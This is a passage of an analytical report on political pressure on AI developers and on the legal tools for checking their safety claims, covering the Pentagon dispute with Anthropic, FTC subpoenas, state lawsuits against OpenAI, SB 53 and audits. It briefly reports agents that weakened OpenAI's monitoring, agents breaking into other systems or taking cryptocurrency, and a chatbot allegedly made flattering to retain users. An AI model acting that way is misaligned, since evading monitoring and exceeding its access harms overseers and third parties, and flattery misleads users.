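Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to challenge Hegseth's two designations separately because he had made them under different laws. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second one by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulation. The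 judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both rulings could stand, since they concern different orders. But the judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and neither reading is final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the other case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse thought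 the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Whether Anthropic gave in depends much less on the courts. Nobody disputes that Hegseth made the threat or that Anthropic refused, although it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company that cared only about pleasing the government would have signed. Refusing may have won Anthropic some goodwill from customers and staff, but it could hardly have counted on that to make up for the loss.

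The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic would protect its other rules, because the company had already given up most of the restrictions the Pentagon disliked. It also kept negotiating after the deadline. The draft that Michael called "very close" would show whether Anthropic had kept the last two limits in full.

### Did other developers give in?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. He later acknowledged that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

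Amodei had just lost a customer to his main rival, so the contract's wording is much better evidence than his opinion of it. If the contract includes the two limits Anthropic wanted, OpenAI didn't give in, and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic looks weaker. If it lets the Pentagon do anything the law allows, OpenAI accepted the term Anthropic had refused.

Google dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. It said that global competition had grown and that democracies should lead in AI. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, when Biden was president. Both companies wanted defence contracts, which explains the two changes at least as well as fear of Trump does.

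### Two model releases in the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis of what it called a "de facto" licensing system. Anthropic's compliance reveals little about its willingness to please politicians, because the order was legally binding.

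The order came less than three months after Lin first blocked the Pentagon's measures, so it may have been another act of retaliation. But officials also had a plausible security reason, because Anthropic's strongest models were very good at hacking. The terms on which the models returned would be more informative than the timing. If Anthropic only improved its security, the stated concern was probably real. If it also softened its public criticism or its position in court, the order worked as a threat.

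OpenAI received a request rather than an order. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, with officials "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later and described the limited release as the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible. It sounds as if OpenAI gave way because it would have suffered more harm by resisting, especially after what had happened to Anthropic.

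The request made OpenAI more cautious, so giving in to politicians did not mean neglecting safety in this case. Anthropic had voluntarily limited Mythos to selected partners in April. OpenAI might have done the same without being asked, and its launch plan from before the request would show whether it meant to. The greater worry is that an official who approves customers one at a time could favour political friends, though no evidence has emerged that anyone did.

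### Where did the White House accord come from?

On 29 September 2026, developers signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump that included a commitment to hire outside auditors. A White House official later cited the accord when calling OpenAI "an incredible partner", in Curi's paraphrase.

There is good reason to think OpenAI would have agreed without pressure. In March 2025 it had proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and asked for relief from state AI laws in return. But each company signed knowing that the government had withdrawn a competitor's models three months earlier, so we can't assume that any of them signed entirely freely.

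OpenAI's 2025 proposal openly offered cooperation in exchange for policy, rather than money for an official act. If the administration promised relief from state laws to get the signatures, the accord would be the same kind of exchange. Drafts of the accord and any side letters would show what each side asked for and gave up.

### Investors and foreign governments

A developer can also come under political influence through its investors. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the hope of future investment could give such investors "some soft power" over the company. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and "then hold firm if they ask". Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. MGX, an investment company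 backed by Abu Dhabi, had invested in OpenAI in 2024.

Amodei's memo is believable evidence that he foresaw the danger, because it embarrassed him, but it doesn't show that he granted any favours. A reader could look for one by comparing what Anthropic said about selling advanced chips to the Gulf before and after the money arrived.

Samin claims that Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, significantly affected Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047. He points out that Anthropic worked hard against a rule that would have made large cloud companies check their customers' identities. He says the rule mattered to Amazon but hardly mattered to Anthropic. That is a fair reason to ask questions, but Anthropic trains its models in Amazon's data centres and might have disliked the rule for its own reasons. Samin also cites no message in which Amazon asked for anything.

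The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that people at OpenAI had once discussed starting a bidding war between countries for its technology. OpenAI denied that this was ever a serious plan. Early-stage companies discuss many bad ideas, so the important question is whether anyone worked on this one, for example by drafting an offer or approaching a government. If no one did, the report shows what some people were willing to consider, but the idea gave no country influence over the company.

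The table places each case on the highest rung that the public evidence reaches.

| Case | Rung | What the company did | Evidence that would settle more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU AI Act | 2 | Tried to persuade | Officials' notes on why the text changed |
| Anthropic and SB 1047 | 2 | Tried to persuade, and won most of its requests | Minutes of private meetings |
| Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. | 2 | OpenAI made no gift itself | Messages linking the gift to a decision |
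| Pentagon's demands on Anthropic | 4, though judges disagree about the motive | Yielded on most limits, resisted on two | The draft contract of 4 March |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | 3 | Agreed; whether it yielded is disputed | The full contract |
| Export-control order | 3 for retaliation | Complied | The terms on which the models returned |
| GPT-5.6 | 4, from reports of Altman's memo | Complied | The launch plan from before the request |
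| White House accord | 2 | Agreed, probably willingly | Drafts and side letters |
| Gulf investment | 1 | Took the money | Policy positions before and after |
| Amazon and SB 1047 | 2 | Lobbied for a change that suited Amazon | Messages between the two companies |
| Bidding war between countries | None | Discussed the idea, by one report; denies a serious plan | An offer or an approach to a government |

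## What can courts, regulators and auditors establish?

Companies and governments hold much of the evidence that would settle these cases, such as draft contracts, minutes and private messages. Reporters usually have to wait for someone to leak it, but courts and regulators can order people to produce it and can punish them for destroying it or lying about it.

### What compulsion adds to journalism

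A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or testify. In an American lawsuit, each side can also demand the other's relevant records and question witnesses under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. Lying under oath is perjury, and lying to a federal agency about a material matter is usually a crime even without an oath.

These powers make selective disclosure less of a problem. A leaker chooses which messages to pass on, as Ilya Sutskever chose the screenshots for his memo about Sam Altman, but a lawyer can ask for every message between two people in a given week. Questioning under oath can also show where a claim came from. OpenAI's lawyer used it to show how much of Sutskever's memo relied on Mira Murati's word.

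Companies can usually withhold their lawyers' confidential advice, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence when the dispute is about what the lawyers said. Regulators also tend to keep what they collect confidential unless they bring a case, so an agency may learn the truth without the public hearing it.

Many cases stop before anyone rules on the facts, and news reports often make the early steps sound more conclusive than they are.

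| Step | What it shows |
|---|---|
| An agency sends a subpoena | The agency wants information |
| A state files a complaint | What its lawyers say they can prove |
| A judge refuses to dismiss the case | The claim would be valid if the allegations were true |
| A judge grants a temporary injunction | The state looks likely to win, on limited evidence |
| The company settles without admitting anything | It preferred the terms to the cost and risk of a trial |
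| A court rules after a trial | The facts that this particular claim required |

Even a trial may not reach the facts, as when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI failed because he had sued too late.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and resolving claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The sum suggests that Meta thought it could lose badly, but a settlement isn't a court's finding about what Meta knew. A settlement can still make later misconduct easier to punish. Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had broken the resulting order.

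### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more.

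These demands don't accuse either company of wrongdoing. To win a deception case, the FTC would have to show that a company's claims or omissions were materially misleading to consumers, but it wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

The request for both marketing materials and incident records suits that test. Suppose a developer advertised in June that it could stop its agents at any moment, but its own log shows that an alarm had failed to stop one in May. Together, the two documents would be strong evidence that the advertisement was misleading. Knowing who received the log would help show whether anyone was lying. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include outside testers, investigators could compare the testers' copies of the results with the company's.

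On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that this appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is mixed. A federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. But OpenAI received a subpoena too, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. A political motive could still affect which companies the FTC investigates and which it sues.

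OpenAI said that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the early reports. Anthropic later said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

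James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Uthmeier also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

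Florida's counts require different proof. The state's consumer law allows penalties if a company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive, so a careless company could lose without having lied. Fraudulent misrepresentation requires knowledge that a statement was false, so a verdict on that count would be much stronger evidence about the company's honesty. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be at most $200,000 if the court counted twenty misleading advertisements, but could reach $10 billion if it counted a million misled users.

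The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers. The lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and plead everything else "upon information and belief". Their account of Altman's conduct comes largely from The New Yorker, other press reports and earlier testimony, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Its errors include dating OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to 2022 instead of July 2023 and omitting that the pledge covered only computing power "secured to date".

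Two passages are still useful because they are specific enough to check. In the first, Florida alleges that Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when the directors asked for proof, they learned that some of those features had not been approved. The public case about Altman's candour has mostly lacked dated statements like this one. The complaint gives no source for it, and Altman has testified in general terms that he is honest. The minutes of the meeting and the panel's records could show whether the allegation is true.

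The second passage concerns the claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from safety review. When asked about it, the company's general counsel reportedly replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." Florida took the quotation from The New Yorker. If it is authentic and complete, the reply makes it less likely that the general counsel gave Altman that advice, though an honest misunderstanding remains possible. Discovery could produce the whole exchange. Florida also says Altman made the claim to OpenAI's "president", but Murati, who testified about a similar conversation, was chief technology officer.

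Florida also relies on chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The logs can prove what ChatGPT wrote, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew about such conversations. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims in three private suits over the same shooting. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If a judge accepts the second argument, claims that ChatGPT is a defective product could fail before anyone tests the evidence.

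By July, Florida's case against OpenAI was in federal court, and Uthmeier wanted it back in state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge sent it back because the federal court lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*), a ruling that has no bearing on whether OpenAI misled anyone.

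On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that his motion used OpenAI's own disclosures, including the Hugging Face breach. It also cited an Axios article about tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating. Most of the incidents examined so far weren't known to have caused real-world harm, and citing the article in court doesn't make it more reliable. The disclosures are stronger evidence, but using them to seek an injunction makes it riskier for every developer to be candid.

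OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier had earlier widened his investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges. Prosecutors would have to meet a much higher standard of proof.

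### The suits by eight other states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions and self-harm and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled people into believing the chatbot was adequately tested. They also blame OpenAI for agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

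The claim about testing is the closest to an allegation of deception. "Adequate" is a vague word, so the states will need to show what OpenAI told consumers and compare it with something definite, such as the tests its own staff recommended. Test plans, unfinished results and records of launch decisions would help. The best evidence for the claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable to keep people talking would be internal experiments that compared different versions. If they showed that a more flattering version kept users longer but harmed some of them, and managers chose it anyway, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the harm.

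The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Pusateri pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

Fortune noted that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would give a judge good reason to hesitate before ordering new safeguards, but it wouldn't excuse a false claim from 2025. The watchdog Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

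The eight states coordinated their suits, so their complaints don't amount to eight independent investigations. Findings from eight judges who weighed the evidence separately would be more informative, especially if the judges agreed.

### When is a misleading safety claim illegal in California?

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the duty to follow one's own framework.

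SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but unreasonably says a model passed every required test can therefore put the company in breach. As with the FTC's test, a violation wouldn't by itself prove intent to deceive.

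The law's definitions leave out a lot, including a developer's exaggerated score on a chatbot leaderboard. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident that comes closest to this exception is the one in OpenAI's October account, in which agents weakened its monitoring. An agent that takes a stranger's cryptocurrency would probably not qualify.

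Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows much larger fines. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for violations such as giving misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million.

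### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 increased its legal risk from misleading investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or misleading omission in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares. They generally don't have to prove that anyone at the company knew the statement was misleading. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

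Suppose an investor paid $100 for a share, news then came out that a safety claim was false, and the share was worth $80 when the investor sued. Damages would start at $20. If the company proved that a general fall in the market caused $15 of the loss, the investor could recover only $5.

Opinions are harder to challenge than facts, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could mislead investors if the company's safety team had just advised the opposite and the company didn't tell them.

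Warnings can also mislead. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Facebook over a warning that presented misuse of users' data as only a possibility when some misuse had already happened. Because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from such suits, an admission of risk in a prospectus is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an ordinary statement against interest.

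For later statements, investors will usually have to prove scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness) under the stricter rule for securities fraud. These laws protect investors rather than the public, so a false claim about a danger that would never affect the share price could go unpunished. OpenAI was at an earlier stage of its own share offering in September, according to Axios, so its safety statements from before any offering carry less of this legal risk.

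### Who protects the whistleblower?

SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This definition might exclude a researcher who trains models. Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The law doesn't protect a post on X or an interview with a journalist, and it doesn't list outside safety groups as recipients.

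The rules of proof favour the employee. Someone who sues must show that their report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate reasons.

Federal law mostly protects people who report particular offences. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties it collects in a large case, and it prohibits agreements that stop people from contacting it. In 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken that rule. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

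An employee who reports a serious danger has less protection if no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover some of these cases, but Congress hadn't passed it by the end of that year.

From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The protections can cover a public disclosure if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent.

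### What must an auditor see?

Auditors can examine a company before anyone sues it. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set. The accord is voluntary, but a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could face an FTC case.

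States have considered making audits compulsory. OpenAI backed a California bill on independent audits "at the 11th hour", according to Curi, whose 2 October article did not report the bill's outcome. Late support is weak evidence that a company wants audits, since it may endorse a bill it dislikes once it expects the bill to pass.

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of tests to permanent access. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between kinds of audit. The lowest level covers time-limited audits of particular systems, while the highest involves continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A company could truthfully advertise a clean audit at the lowest level, but that would be poor evidence against an allegation of deception.

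What an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|
| "We tested the model before using it" | Original test logs with dates, including abandoned runs, and records of when staff first used the model |
| "We reported every serious incident" | All monitoring alerts, and the reasons staff gave for dismissing them |
| "Staff can safely raise concerns" | Confidential interviews with people the auditor chose, and the later pay and duties of those who complained |
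| "Our executives didn't know" | Their messages, the briefings they received, and interviews with whoever wrote the briefings |

The auditor also has to choose the sample. Suppose staff wrongly dismissed 5% of a company's alerts. If an auditor picks 59 alerts at random, the chance of finding at least one wrongly dismissed alert is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If the company picks the 59 alerts, the auditor may find no wrong dismissals even if there are many.

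### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work.

The best test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

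The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. AI audits are also harder to check, because a judgement about safety culture can't be verified by repeating a measurement, as chimney emissions can. But the same design could work for AI developers. They could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors for fixed terms and send a second team to repeat part of their work. Even auditors who take no money from a developer would need this protection, because they depend on the company for access and may fear losing it if they publish harsh findings.
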